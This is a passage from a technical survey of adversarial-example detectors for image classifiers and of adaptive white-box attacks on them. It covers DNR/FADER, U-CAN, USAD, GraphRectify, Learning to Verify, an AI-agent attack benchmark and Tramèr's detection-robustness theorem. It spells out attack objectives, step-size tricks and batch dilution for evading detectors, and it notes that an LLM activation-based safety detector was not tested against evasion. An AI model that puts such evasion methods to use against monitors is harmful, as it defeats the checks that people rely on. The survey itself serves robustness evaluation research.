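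- $\partial s_{l,c}/\partial u_{l,c} = -\frac{2}{\sigma^2}\,s_{l,c}\,(u_{l,c}-\bar u_{l,c})$, where $\bar u_{l,c}$ is the weighted average of the stored map points, as for the density detector above.
- $\partial S/\partial s_{l,c}$ is a weighted sum of kernel derivatives.

The third factor contains the density itself, which would cause trouble in practice. Crecchi and colleagues trained their mappers on C&W examples to place such images away from the natural ones. An attack whose first phase is plain C&W would therefore start where the densities are close to zero, and the gradient would nearly vanish. Run naively, it would probably fail and make the detector look robust. The remedy is to begin the second phase with a different term, which skips the combiner and works on logarithms:

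$$R(x') = \sum_l \max\big(m_l - \log s_{l,t}(x'),\ 0\big),$$

where $m_l$ is the median of $\log s_{l,t}$ over natural images of the target class. It reaches zero when the target class has a typical density at every monitored layer, which is the pattern that Crecchi and colleagues describe for natural inputs. This doesn't guarantee acceptance, because the combiner also uses the scores of the other classes. The attacker would therefore finish with the full objective, starting from a point where its gradient is no longer negligible.

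Feature matching is an alternative that needs neither the mappers nor the combiner. If $x'$ had the same activations as a natural image of class $t$ at every monitored layer, all the densities would agree and the detector would have to treat the two images alike. But the early layers of a network retain most of the image, so matching them closely may mean copying the picture. The map demands much less. With two-dimensional maps, four layers and ten classes, the detector's decision depends on only 80 coordinates, while an MNIST image has 784 pixels and a CIFAR-10 image 3,072. Write $J$ for the matrix of derivatives of those coordinates with respect to the pixels. If $J$ has full rank, the smallest change that shifts the coordinates by $\Delta$ is, to first order,

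$$\delta = J^{\top}(JJ^{\top})^{-1}\Delta .$$

Compression therefore leaves the attacker a lot of freedom, but it doesn't determine how large the change $\delta$ must be. If the map coordinates respond only weakly to the pixels, $\delta$ must be large, and the altered image may no longer pass for the original.

Two observations suggest that the attack would succeed. Crecchi and colleagues found that t-SNE separates natural from adversarial activations better in deeper layers, so the early layers, where feature matching is hardest, probably contribute the least evidence. Also, a map trained only on natural images placed adversarial images among them. If the final map does the same with images unlike its C&W training examples, the attacker only has to find such images. The closest precedent is the uncompressed density detector, where the attack nearly doubled the distortion on MNIST but was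 unnecessary on CIFAR-10. Evading the t-SNE detector might require more distortion than that, because it monitors more layers and was trained on adversarial examples.

There appears to be no published white-box test of the t-SNE detector, by Crecchi and colleagues or by anyone else.

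## Detectors tested against adaptive attacks since 2020

The closest experiments to a white-box test of the t-SNE detector are on related detectors. Biggio, one of the t-SNE detector's three designers, also co-wrote Deep Neural Rejection, and the group that developed the t-SNE detector later sped that method up in *FADER*. Both papers include an attack aimed at the detector itself. Most designers now attack their own detectors, but the robustness they report depends heavily on the strength of the attack.

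### Deep Neural Rejection and FADER

Sotgiu, Demontis and colleagues (2020), in *Deep neural rejection against adversarial examples*, reject inputs whose features look anomalous at several layers of the network. Unlike the t-SNE detector, theirs needs no adversarial examples for training. At each monitored layer, a support vector machine gives every class $c$ a score:

$$s_c(z) = \sum_i \alpha_{i,c}\, e^{-\gamma\|z-z_i\|^2} + b_c .$$

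Here $z$ is the input's feature vector at that layer, the $z_i$ are training points that the machine stores, and the weights $\alpha_{i,c}$ and the constant $b_c$ are learned in training. The formula is a kernel density estimate with learned weights, in which points of class $c$ raise the score and points of other classes lower it. Far from all the stored points, every term is close to zero, so no class gets a high score. Another support vector machine, the combiner, takes the scores from all the layers as input and outputs one final score per class. The detector rejects the input if the highest final score is below a threshold.

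Comparing each input with so many stored points is slow. In *FADER*, Crecchi and colleagues replaced the support vector machines with small networks that use nearly the same formula but have a fixed number of reference points, whose positions and widths are adjusted in training. On CIFAR-10, this cut the number of reference points from 25,555 to 1,000 and the time to classify 5,000 images from 16.9 seconds to 4.9. The undefended network took 1.2 seconds.

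To attack both versions, they solved

$$\min_{\|x'-x\|\le\epsilon}\ s_y(x') - \max_{j\notin\{0,y\}} s_j(x'),$$

where $y$ is the true class and class 0 stands for rejection. The attack lowers the score of the true class and raises that of the strongest wrong class. Leaving out class 0 matters, because an attack that only lowered the true class's score could easily end among the rejected inputs. A high score for a wrong class both fools the classifier and satisfies the detector, so the attack doesn't need a separate detector term or a weight to balance the two.

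Standard PGD takes steps of a fixed length, and against Deep Neural Rejection it often got stuck inside rejection regions, where the gradient is close to zero. How flat these regions are depends strongly on $\gamma$, which sets how narrow the detector's Gaussian bumps are. The slope of one bump at distance $d$ from its centre is $2\gamma d\,e^{-\gamma d^2}$. At $d = 3$ that is 0.24 for $\gamma = 0.1$ but only 0.0007 for $\gamma = 1$. The improved attack, PGD-LS, tries one step, doubles its length about ten times, and keeps the length that gives the lowest value of the objective. The longest step is hundreds of times the first, which can carry the attack across a flat region.

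The table gives accuracy under each attack, with L2 budgets of 1.5 on MNIST, 0.2 on CIFAR-10 and 1.0 on a ten-class subset of ImageNet. A rejected adversarial image counts as correct, and every detector has a threshold that rejects 10% of clean images. "Single layer" means a detector that uses only one late layer.

| Classifier | MNIST: PGD | MNIST: PGD-LS | CIFAR-10: PGD | CIFAR-10: PGD-LS | ImageNet subset: PGD | ImageNet subset: PGD-LS |
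|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| Single layer | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.41 |
| Single layer, FADER version | 0.84 | 0.59 | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.40 |
| Deep Neural Rejection | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.95 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Deep Neural Rejection, FADER version | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.55 |

Both attacks use knowledge of the defence and differ mainly in how they choose the step size. Switching from PGD to the other attack lowered Deep Neural Rejection's score from 1.00 to 0.71 on MNIST and from 0.95 to 0.53 on CIFAR-10. PGD alone would have made the detector look almost immune on CIFAR-10, where the undefended network scored 0.38. The 1.00 on MNIST was a warning sign because it exceeded the detector's 0.961 on clean digits. PGD was pushing digits into rejection regions, where they counted as successes for the defence.

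The gap between the two attacks was also larger where $\gamma$ was larger. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, where the combiner had $\gamma = 1$, PGD overstated the accuracy by 0.29 and 0.42. On the ImageNet subset, where it had $\gamma = 0.1$, the gap was only 0.03. This pattern fits the explanation that Crecchi and colleagues give, but three data sets are too few to confirm it, especially since the networks also differ.

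On CIFAR-10, standard PGD was a stronger attack than PGD-LS against every classifier except Deep Neural Rejection. Since a real attacker can try both, the fair figure for each classifier is the lower of its two. These are 0.38 for the undefended network, 0.40 for both FADER versions, 0.43 for the original single-layer detector and 0.53 for Deep Neural Rejection.

These gains look smaller still after allowing for the 10% of clean images that the detectors reject. If the undefended network rejected a random tenth of its inputs, it would lose the same share of clean images, and its accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 would be $0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.38 \approx 0.44$. Only Deep Neural Rejection does better than that. On MNIST and the ImageNet subset, the same calculation gives 0.28 and 0.31, and all the detectors do clearly better. Rejection therefore helps an attacked network in some settings, though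 by much less than the first attack suggested. Even 0.53 is only an upper bound, because a better search could lower it further.

*FADER* describes the t-SNE detector but does not test it. Standard PGD could stall against this detector in the same way, since rejected inputs probably have densities close to zero.

### Contrastive auxiliary networks

Mizrahi, Lapid and Sipper (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain*, tried to make adversarial features easier to separate from normal ones. Their method, U-CAN, leaves the classifier frozen and attaches a small auxiliary network to each of many layers. Each network maps its layer's features to a point on a sphere, and training pulls that point towards a learned centre for the image's class.

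The training loss, ArcFace, comes from face recognition. When it computes the probability of the correct class, it adds a margin $m$ to the angle between the point and its centre. With a margin of 0.5 radians, a point 60° from its centre counts as if it were about 89° away, and its cosine similarity drops from 0.5 to 0.02. Training therefore keeps tightening the clusters after an ordinary loss would have mostly stopped doing so. Mizrahi and colleagues then applied existing detectors to the new points, using Deep Neural Rejection and a method that checks whether an image's nearest neighbours at each layer support the prediction.

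The refined features improved both. Averaged over three data sets and three architectures, at a budget of 8/255 per pixel, the F1 score of Deep Neural Rejection rose from 78.3% to 95.1% against PGD and from 77.9% to 85.8% against AutoAttack.

The meaning of these scores is less clear. If half the images are adversarial, a detector that flags everything has an F1 of 66.7%. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-50, Deep Neural Rejection without the refined features scored between 66.5% and 67.1% on all four attacks, about the same as flagging everything. Mizrahi and colleagues also chose the threshold with the best F1 separately for each attack, model and data set, which a defender who doesn't know the attack in advance can't do.

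The U-CAN paper reports no attack that takes the detector into account, although Lapid and Sipper had earlier co-written *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure*, which trains detectors against exactly such attackers. The paper argues that U-CAN's refined features are useful because small changes to the input move them a long way. The omission matters because an attacker who follows the detector's gradient could use the same sensitivity to move them back. Work on language models has a similar gap. In *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) flag unusual activations after training on safe data alone, but their AUCs of 0.86 to 0.94 on the five larger models are for unsafe content that was not designed to evade the detector.

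### Testing batches instead of single inputs

A detector can also pool evidence from many inputs. *USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a batch of incoming images comes from the same distribution as a set of clean reference images. To set the threshold, it repeatedly shuffles the reference and incoming images together and recomputes the test statistic after each shuffle. A threshold at the 95th percentile of these values limits false alarms to 5% of clean batches, whatever the distribution of clean images.

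USAD combines two statistics, both computed from the classifier's last hidden layer. The variance discrepancy compares how spread out the two sets of features are. With a Gaussian kernel, the spread of a set is one minus the average similarity between pairs of its members:

$$V = 1 - \text{average of } e^{-\|f(x_i)-f(x_j)\|^2/\sigma^2} \text{ over all pairs } i \neq j .$$

If pairs of clean images have an average similarity of 0.6 and pairs of incoming images 0.8, the spreads are 0.4 and 0.2, and the discrepancy is their squared difference, 0.04. The perturbation-based covariance discrepancy adds random noise to each image many times, records how the features vary, and compares these patterns of variation between the two sets. The idea is that adversarial images tend to sit near a decision boundary, where features are less stable under noise.

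For the adaptive test, Zhou and colleagues ran PGD on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 4/255, raising the classifier's loss while lowering the statistic under attack. The table gives the share of fully adversarial batches that each test flagged:

| Statistic | Batch size | Ordinary PGD | Adaptive PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance discrepancy | 10 | 1.000 | 0.186 |
| Variance discrepancy | 50 | 1.000 | 0.614 |
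| Covariance discrepancy | 10 | 0.486 | 0.388 |
| Covariance discrepancy | 50 | 1.000 | 0.914 |
| USAD (both) | 10 | 1.000 | 0.818 |
| USAD (both) | 50 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

At the smaller batch size, the variance discrepancy detected attacks perfectly when the attacker was unaware of the detector, but was nearly useless when the attacker knew about it. This is not surprising, because this measure reduces the whole batch to a single number, which the attacker only has to bring back to its normal value. The covariance discrepancy did much worse against the unaware attacker, but its performance dropped less against the aware one. Zhou and colleagues suggest that an attacker can hardly remove the instability that the covariance discrepancy measures without weakening the attack.

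The combined test performed well only on batches made up entirely of adversarial images, and an attacker can mix in clean ones. When 40 of the 50 images in each batch were clean, USAD flagged 35% of batches, even though the attack ignored the detector. The variance discrepancy alone flagged 78%, and the covariance discrepancy alone flagged 7%, slightly above the 5% false alarm rate. However, an adaptive attack suppresses the variance discrepancy, and the main experiments test dilution and adaptation separately. An attacker who hid a few adaptive images among clean ones would probably get most batches past the test.

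Flagging a batch also doesn't identify which images in it are adversarial. Zhou and colleagues present the test as a monitoring layer that triggers other defences or a human check, and warn that harmless changes in the data can also set it off. The t-SNE detector, by contrast, has to judge each input on its own.

### Moving a detector to a new classifier

A detector that uses a network's features is tied to that network. In *GraphRectify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) asked whether such a detector can be kept when the classifier changes. Their detector turns features from four stages of the classifier into vectors of 128 numbers each and builds a small graph from the similarities between the vectors. A second network takes this graph and outputs the probability that the input is adversarial. When a new classifier replaces the old one, they keep the second network and train only the layers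 that turn the new classifier's features into vectors.

The detector's average AUC was 0.299 without that translation, which is worse than chance, and 0.877 with it. A detector trained from scratch on the new network averaged 0.840. These averages cover three data sets, three changes of architecture and five amounts of training data. The t-SNE detector would have the same problem, because changing the classifier would make all its mappers and densities obsolete.

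All these figures are for attackers who know the detector. With $r$ for the detector's logit, which is positive when it leans towards "adversarial", the attack solves

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le 8/255}\ L\big(f(x+\delta), y\big) - \log\left(1+e^{r(x+\delta)}\right).$$

The first term rewards a wrong answer from the classifier, and the second penalises a high detector score. Both have a weight of 1 throughout. GraphRectify's AUC varied with the method that solved the problem:

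| Attack | Steps | AUC of GraphRectify |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1 | 0.836 |
| PGD | 20 | 0.874 |
| C&W-style, with a loss based on logits | 40 | 0.885 |
| APGD-style, which adapts its step size | 100 | 0.912 |

A longer search should find inputs that the detector scores lower, but the single-step attack damaged detection the most and the 100-step attack the least. Athalye and colleagues list one-step attacks outperforming iterative ones as a sign of masked gradients. Some of the difference may come from one-step images that never fooled the classifier and so still look fairly normal, but the fixed weights are another possible explanation.

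The classifier's loss has no upper limit, so a long search can keep raising it after the classifier is already wrong. For example, one image might have a classifier loss of 20 and a detector logit of 5, which means the detector assigns a 99% probability that the image is adversarial. Another might have a loss of 3, which is ample to fool the classifier, and a logit of −3, so the detector accepts it. Their objectives are $20 - 5.0 = 15.0$ and $3 - 0.05 \approx 2.95$, so the attack selects the first image even though the detector catches it. This is the perturbation waste that Bryniarski and colleagues described, and a longer search makes it worse. The AUC of 0.877 is therefore likely to be too high. Even against this attack, the detector classified only 70.8% of inputs correctly at its fixed threshold of 0.5.

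### Training a second network against the attack

A month later, the same two researchers published a detector that they had trained on attacks against itself. In their next paper, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Learning to Verify*, keep the classifier fixed and train a second network, the verifier, which starts as a copy of it. The suspicion score is

$$A(x) = 1 - \pi(\hat y \mid x),$$

where $\hat y$ is the class that the classifier predicts and $\pi(\hat y \mid x)$ is the probability that the verifier gives to that class. If the classifier answers "cat" and the verifier gives "cat" a probability of 0.1, the score is 0.9. The threshold for each predicted class is the 95th percentile of the score on clean images, which makes the false-positive rate about 5%.

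To train the verifier $g$, they generate a hard example from each image by solving

$$\min_{\|u-x\|_\infty\le 8/255}\ \ell(f(u), r) - \ell(g(u), y) + 0.05\, G(u, r),$$

where $\ell$ is the cross-entropy loss, $f$ the classifier, $y$ the true class and $r$ a chosen wrong class. The first term makes the classifier answer $r$, and the second makes the verifier lose sight of $y$. The third uses what they call activation signatures. For each class they pick up to 256 activations that best separate real members of the class from adversarial images aimed at it, and $G$ measures how far $u$ is from the typical values for class $r$. The verifier then learns to give the correct label $y$ to these examples. In effect it is an adversarially trained classifier that has a veto over the ordinary one.

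They attacked each detector through its own score, including four simpler ones for comparison. On CIFAR-10, with PGD and a budget of 8/255, the results were:

| Detector | AUC | Successful attacks that it accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier | 0.791 | 57% |
| Logistic regression on activations | 0.030 | 98% |
| Mahalanobis distance, ignoring correlations between features | 0.006 | 100% |
| Energy, a score from all the logits | 0.019 | 99% |
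| Highest softmax probability | 0.027 | 99% |

An AUC of 0.006 means that the detector almost always rates adversarial images as more normal than clean ones. This can happen because the attack can keep lowering the suspicion score after it passes the threshold. The result is among the most direct evidence of recent years on density-based detection, because the Mahalanobis score is a Gaussian density in feature space. However, the test used a simplified version of Lee and colleagues' detector, and it does not show what compression would add.

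Training against the attack accounts for nearly all of the verifier's advantage. Without it, the AUC under PGD fell from 81.66% to 0.98%, and the share of attacks accepted rose from 53.80% to 99.80%. The signatures improved the verifier's accuracy on clean images but did not help detection. A version without them had a higher AUC on CIFAR-10 (0.832 versus 0.791) and accepted fewer attacks (51% versus 57%).

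GraphRectify's training examples came from PGD on the classifier alone, as they would for any detector without adaptive training. In *Learning to Verify*, every detector trained or built that way failed under direct attack, including a logistic regression on the same kind of internal activations that GraphRectify uses. GraphRectify might be much more robust than all of them, but its AUC of 0.877 seems more likely to be the result of a weaker attack.

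The verifier is itself weak against attacks in another norm. With a C&W-style attack and an L2 budget of 3.0, it accepted 96% of successful attacks on CIFAR-10 and 95% on SVHN, but only 38% on STL-10, a set of larger photographs. Vashagh and Razavi-Far correctly describe this as a limit on robustness across types of perturbation, but the size of the budget matters too. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so changing every one by 8/255 gives an L2 distance of $\sqrt{3072}\times 8/255 \approx 1.74$. The L2 attacker was therefore allowed changes 1.7 times as large as any used to train the verifier. STL-10 images have 27,648 values at their original size, and the same calculation gives 5.2. If the experiments kept that size, the L2 budget was smaller than the training budget there, which would explain the better result.

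Even within the training budget, the verifier gives little protection, with an AUC of 0.791. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it caught 21.5% of attacks on CIFAR-10. Its AUCs against three different L∞ attacks were 0.791, 0.791 and 0.792, and Vashagh and Razavi-Far take this as a sign that the verifier has learned something that such attacks share. It may also mean that the three attacks are nearly the same. One is PGD, one is PGD with an adaptive step size, and the third starts from AutoAttack's images and refines them with PGD against the detector.

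### What makes an adaptive test credible

Most of the errors in these evaluations would have shown up under a few simple checks.

Evaluations should raise the attack budget until the defence fails. Accuracy on any security evaluation curve should collapse at large budgets. For a detector, it should reach zero even when rejections count as correct, because the attacker can substitute a natural image of another class, which the detector should accept. Crecchi and colleagues plotted accuracy for L2 budgets up to 5 on MNIST and 2 on CIFAR-10. When the attacker didn't know the defence, accuracy on MNIST rose again at the largest budgets for several detectors, because the images had moved past the wrong class and ended up far from all the data. A test at one budget can't reveal this rise.

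Tests should include different kinds of attack. In *FADER*, each of the two step-size rules was stronger against some classifiers, so the lower accuracy is the one to report. Changing the loss, the weights or the starting point is more likely to expose a failure than trying another variant of PGD. An attack that ignores the detector's score is also worth including, because such an attack defeated the detector based on local intrinsic dimensionality.

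Comparing weak attacks with strong ones can reveal a faulty attack. Something is wrong with the attack if one step succeeds more often than a hundred, or if the model is more accurate under attack than on clean inputs.

A detector's threshold should be set on clean data before any attack, which was not done for U-CAN's F1 scores. An AUC needs no threshold, but it should be reported with a detection rate at a fixed false-positive rate.

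The detectors in this section meet these conditions unevenly:

| Detector | Attacks aimed at the detector | Budgets in the main adaptive test | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Neural Rejection, FADER | PGD with two step-size rules | A range of L2 budgets | Rejects 10% of clean inputs |
| U-CAN | None reported | None | Best F1 for each attack |
| USAD | PGD | L∞ 4/255 | Flags 5% of clean batches |
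| GraphRectify | FGSM, PGD, APGD-style, C&W-style | L∞ 8/255 | Fixed at 0.5, with no set false-positive rate |
| Learning to Verify | Three based on PGD, one C&W-style, one L2 PGD | L∞ 8/255, L2 3.0 | Rejects about 5% of clean inputs |

Counting only successful attacks keeps a detector from getting credit, or blame, for harmless images. Vashagh and Razavi-Far confirmed that each image in the verifier's test fooled the classifier and stayed within the budget. They published their code, as did Zhou and colleagues, so other people can run attacks that the designers didn't think of, provided the code still works.

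### Attacks by AI agents

Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) built *AutoAdvExBench*, a benchmark in which an AI agent receives a defence's code and 1,000 images and has to produce adversarial examples within a set L∞ budget. They searched more than 600,000 papers for defences against adversarial examples and narrowed them to 211 that were distinct and had public code. After a few hours' work on each, they could run the code of only 46. Outdated libraries and missing instructions caused most of the failures. The benchmark contains 51 implementations from those 46 papers and 24 simplified versions of known defences from a training course.

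The agent has to attack each defence in the same four steps a human attacker would use. It must run the defence on an image, make it differentiable, get a useful gradient for a single FGSM step, and extend that to PGD. An attack succeeds if it cuts the defence's accuracy to less than half of its accuracy on clean images. The best agent on the 51 real defences, built on the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet, broke 11 of them. The earlier Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 6 according to the paper's text, or 9 according to a figure caption. On the 24 simplified defences, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better, breaking 18 while Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke 13.

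The counts at each step show where the newer model's attempts failed:

| Step | Real defences (of 51) that passed it |
|---|---|
| Run the defence correctly | 31 |
| Make it differentiable | 22 |
| One useful FGSM step | 13 |
| Successful PGD attack | 11 |

Twenty attempts ended before the agent had anything to attack, and many of the rest ended at non-differentiable parts of the defence. When gradients existed but were not useful, the agent never found the cause. In one case it wrote its own gradient for a non-differentiable step, but that gradient returned the sum of the pixels. No model broke any of the 16 defences written in an early version of TensorFlow, because the models kept calling functions that version doesn't have. Giving an agent a published paper describing a successful attack on the defence made little difference.

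These results date from early 2025, and AI agents have become much better at programming since then. The results are therefore a poor guide to what an agent could do now, but they show which parts of the work were hard for agents then. An agent that can't repair a masked gradient will tend to report that a defence is robust, a mistake human evaluators have also made.

Automated attacks could matter most for detectors that nobody has attacked. Carlini and colleagues note that researchers seldom regard breaking a single defence as a contribution, so attack papers usually break eight, ten or thirteen at once to illustrate a new kind of failure. A small detector from a 2019 symposium may never be included in such a paper, so the lack of a published attack is only weak evidence that it would survive one. Running an agent against one defence cost between \$0.51 and \$3.74, depending on the model.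 At that price, researchers could test the t-SNE detector and many others like it, if someone first produced a working implementation.

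## Why robust detection is about as hard as robust classification

Many detectors are never tested against a proper attack, but Tramèr found a way to check their claimed robustness without one. The check uses a theorem that any robust detector can be converted into a robust classifier for perturbations half as large. Researchers know fairly well how robust the best classifiers are, so they can work out how robust a classifier the detector's results imply and judge whether that is believable.

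### Counting a detector's errors

Let $f(x)$ be either a class or the symbol $\bot$, which means "reject". The robust risk with detection at budget $\epsilon$ is

$$R^{\epsilon}_{\text{adv-det}}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{d(x,\hat x)\le\epsilon}\mathbf{1}\{f(x)\neq y \ \text{ or }\ f(\hat x)\notin\{y,\bot\}\}\right],$$

where $d$ is any metric, such as the L2 or L∞ distance. The system succeeds on a natural input $x$ only if it labels $x$ correctly and if, for every $\hat x$ within $\epsilon$ of it, it either rejects $\hat x$ or gives the right label. Rejecting a natural input counts as an error, so a detector that rejects everything has a risk of 1.

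Suppose a system sees 100 images. It mislabels 5 before any attack and wrongly rejects 3 more. For another 12, some altered version within the budget gets past the detector with a wrong label. The system's ordinary risk is 8%. Its robust risk with detection is 20%, so its robust accuracy with detection is 80%.

### From a detector to a classifier

Take a detector with risk $\alpha$ and robust risk with detection $\beta$ at distance $\epsilon$. The theorem gives a classifier, with no option to reject, that has risk at most $\alpha$ and robust risk at most $\beta$ at distance $\epsilon/2$. It handles an input $\hat x$ as follows:

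1. Run the detector on $\hat x$. If the detector accepts, output its label.
2. If it rejects, search for any input $x'$ within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat x$ that the detector accepts, and output the label of $x'$.
3. If there is no such input, guess.

To see why this works, take a natural input $x$ on which the detector succeeds at distance $\epsilon$, and let an attacker move it to some $\hat x$ at most $\epsilon/2$ away. If the detector accepts $\hat x$, the label must be right, because $\hat x$ is well within $\epsilon$ of $x$. If the detector rejects $\hat x$, the search can't come back empty, because $x$ itself lies within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat x$ and the detector accepts it. The search may find some other $x'$ instead, but by the triangle inequality

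$$d(x,x') \le d(x,\hat x) + d(\hat x,x') \le \tfrac{\epsilon}{2}+\tfrac{\epsilon}{2} = \epsilon ,$$

so $x'$ is also within $\epsilon$ of $x$, and an accepted input there must have the right label. The classifier is therefore right wherever the detector succeeds. It also copies the detector's answer on every natural input that the detector accepts, so it loses no clean accuracy.

Suppose class A is at 0 on a line and class B is at 10. A detector answers A below 2, answers B above 8 and rejects everything between. An attacker can move either point by up to 8 without getting a wrong label accepted. A classifier that searches within 4 of its input for an accepted point, and returns that point's label, then withstands moves of up to 4. If the attacker moves the point at 0 to 4, the search covers 0 to 8, where every accepted point is labeled A.

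The argument comes from coding theory. Suppose a sender transmits each bit three times, so that the only valid messages are 000 and 111. Up to two flipped bits can't turn one valid message into the other, so the receiver can detect two errors. The receiver can correct only one, by choosing the nearest valid message, so 010 becomes 000. In this analogy, a natural input corresponds to a valid message, and an adversarial example corresponds to a message with errors.

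### From a classifier to a detector

The theorem has a converse. A classifier with robust risk $\beta$ at distance $\epsilon/2$ yields a detector with robust risk with detection at most $\beta$ at distance $\epsilon$. The detector rejects $\hat x$ if the classifier gives a different label to any point within $\epsilon/2$ of it. Suppose the attacker moves $x$ by $\epsilon$ to $\hat x$ and the detector accepts a wrong label there. Then the classifier gives that wrong label to every point within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat x$, including the midpoint between $x$ and $\hat x$. The midpoint is also within $\epsilon/2$ of $x$, so the classifier wasn't robust on $x$ to begin with. (L2 and L∞ always supply a midpoint, though not every metric does.)

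In this direction, the detector's clean accuracy drops to the classifier's robust accuracy, because the detector also rejects natural inputs that lie close to a decision boundary. A classifier with 94% clean accuracy and 74% robust accuracy at 8/255 would give a detector with 74% robust accuracy at 16/255 and 74% clean accuracy. The detector would reject about one in five of the natural images that the classifier labels correctly.

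### The 90% example, then and now

Tramèr illustrates the theorem with two imaginary defences on CIFAR-10. Defence A is a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at an L∞ budget of 4/255. Defence B can also reject inputs, and has 90% robust accuracy with detection at 8/255. When Tramèr wrote, the best classifier trained without external data reached about 79% at 4/255, so researchers would have doubted defence A. By the theorem, the claim for defence B is equivalent, apart from the computation required, even though it sounds more modest.

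Robust classifiers have improved since then. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests CIFAR-10 models at a perturbation size of 8/255. At that size, the best model trained without external data in the work behind the 79% figure has 64.6% robust accuracy. The top model in April 2026 had 73.7% robust accuracy and 93.7% accuracy on clean images. Its designers trained it on an additional 300 million synthetic images.

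The leaderboard doesn't list accuracy at 4/255. The leading model's accuracy there must lie between its 73.7% at 8/255 and its 93.7% on clean images, which doesn't settle whether any model has reached 90%. About 40% of the older model's total drop in accuracy had occurred by 4/255. If the leading model's accuracy falls in the same way, it is roughly 86% at 4/255, and the gap to defence B's claim shrinks from 11 points to about 4. A claim like defence B's would then still be a record, but it would not be absurd.

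Two other models have higher reported robust accuracy. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) names MeanSparse as the most robust CIFAR-10 model on the leaderboard, with 75.3% against AutoAttack. RobustBench also lists a stronger attack, which used BPDA to get around the model's extra processing step and cut its accuracy to 73.1%. That is below the leader, the model that MeanSparse modifies. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues) reports 75.0% for a vision transformer, with 95.8% on clean images. The paper tests it only with AutoAttack, and the model wasn't on the leaderboard in April 2026.

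Progress may also be approaching a limit. Bartoldson et al., who trained the leading model, predict in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* that robust accuracy at 8/255 will level off near 90% however much data and computation go into training. They estimate from a small test that human accuracy levels off there too, because some attacks within that budget produce images that no longer show the original class. If robust accuracy at 8/255 can't go much above 90%, the theorem implies that no detector could have much more than 90% robust accuracy with detection at 16/255.

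Robust classifiers also lose accuracy on clean images. The 98 models that Bunzel studied for this setting were on average 7.6 points less accurate than ordinary networks of the same or a similar architecture. Adding a detector to an ordinary network lowers clean accuracy only through false positives. Since the constructed classifier has the same clean accuracy as the network with its detector, a highly robust detector with few false positives would imply a robust classifier that avoids most of this loss.

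### Fourteen published detectors

Tramèr applied the theorem to 14 published detectors. Few of the papers reported the robust risk with detection, so Tramèr bounded it by adding up the errors they did report:

$$R^{\epsilon}_{\text{adv-det}} \le \text{false-positive rate} + \text{false-negative rate} + \text{the classifier's clean error}.$$

This can count the same image twice, so the real claims may be stronger. Twelve of the 14 detectors implied a classifier better than the best one known at half the budget, though two of those 12 were ahead by only a few points.

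Five of the 14 score inputs by a density or by distances between features. These are the kernel density detector of Feinman and colleagues, the Mahalanobis detector of Lee and colleagues, the LID detector, the density-ratio detector of Miller and colleagues, and *A General Framework For Detecting Anomalous Inputs to DNN Classifiers* (2020), which uses the classes of an input's nearest neighbours at each layer. A sixth, a generative classifier, models the density of the images themselves. All six were among the twelve:

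| Detector | Data set and budget ε | Implied accuracy at ε/2 | Best classifier at ε/2 in Tramèr's comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| LID | MNIST, L2 4.2 | at least 99% | 72% |
| Nearest neighbours at each layer | MNIST, L2 8.9 | at least 74% | 0% |
| Nearest neighbours at each layer | CIFAR-10, L2 4.0 | at least 56% | 10% |
| Kernel density and dropout | CIFAR-10, L2 2.7 | at least 43% | 36% |
| Density ratio | CIFAR-10, L2 2.9 | at least 75% | 30% |
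| Mahalanobis distance | CIFAR-10, L∞ 20/255 | at least 81% | 59% |
| Generative classifier | CIFAR-10, L∞ 26/255 | at least 80% | 44% |

The kernel density result looks modest partly because the underlying network misclassified 17% of clean images, and the bound subtracts all of those errors.

The nearest-neighbour detector is the most instructive case because its designers had run an adaptive attack. On CIFAR-10 it missed at most 19% of attacks and rejected at most 20% of normal images, and the classifier had a clean error of 5%, which leaves a robust accuracy of at least 56%. On MNIST the L2 budget of 8.9 was much larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest digit of another class, so an attacker could often have replaced the image with a real digit of another class. The adaptive attack didn't find this solution, so it was far too weak.

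Some of these implied accuracies would still be records. The leading classifiers have about 75% robust accuracy at 8/255 and must have less at any larger budget, so they fall short of the 81% implied by the Mahalanobis results at 10/255 and the 80% implied for the generative classifier at 13/255. The 43% implied for the kernel density detector at an L2 distance of 1.35 may no longer be remarkable.

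The two detectors that didn't exceed the state of the art show that passing the check isn't evidence of robustness. One of them measures whether random noise changes the logits. It implied a classifier with only 66% robust accuracy at 4/255, against 79% for the best classifier, yet an adaptive attack later reduced its detection rate to zero. Attackers have evaded or badly weakened at least eight of the 14 detectors, including three of the ten that Carlini and Wagner had broken in 2017.

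Tramèr left out papers that gave only an AUC, since an AUC doesn't translate into a robust risk. The t-SNE detector's paper gives only an average accuracy under attack, which was above 0.7 on CIFAR-10. A worst-case accuracy of 0.7 at an L2 budget of 1.7 would imply a classifier with 70% robust accuracy at a budget of 0.85, where Tramèr's comparison model had 66%. Crecchi and colleagues would then have beaten the best adversarially trained network with a small LeNet-type network. But they averaged over budgets, and small budgets are easier to defend against, so it is unclear whether their figures imply this.

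Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, test the attack rather than the robustness claim. They modify the defended network slightly so that an adversarial example is certain to exist, then run the evaluator's attack on the modified network. If the attack fails to find one, it is too weak to support any conclusion about the original network.

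### What the theorem does not cover

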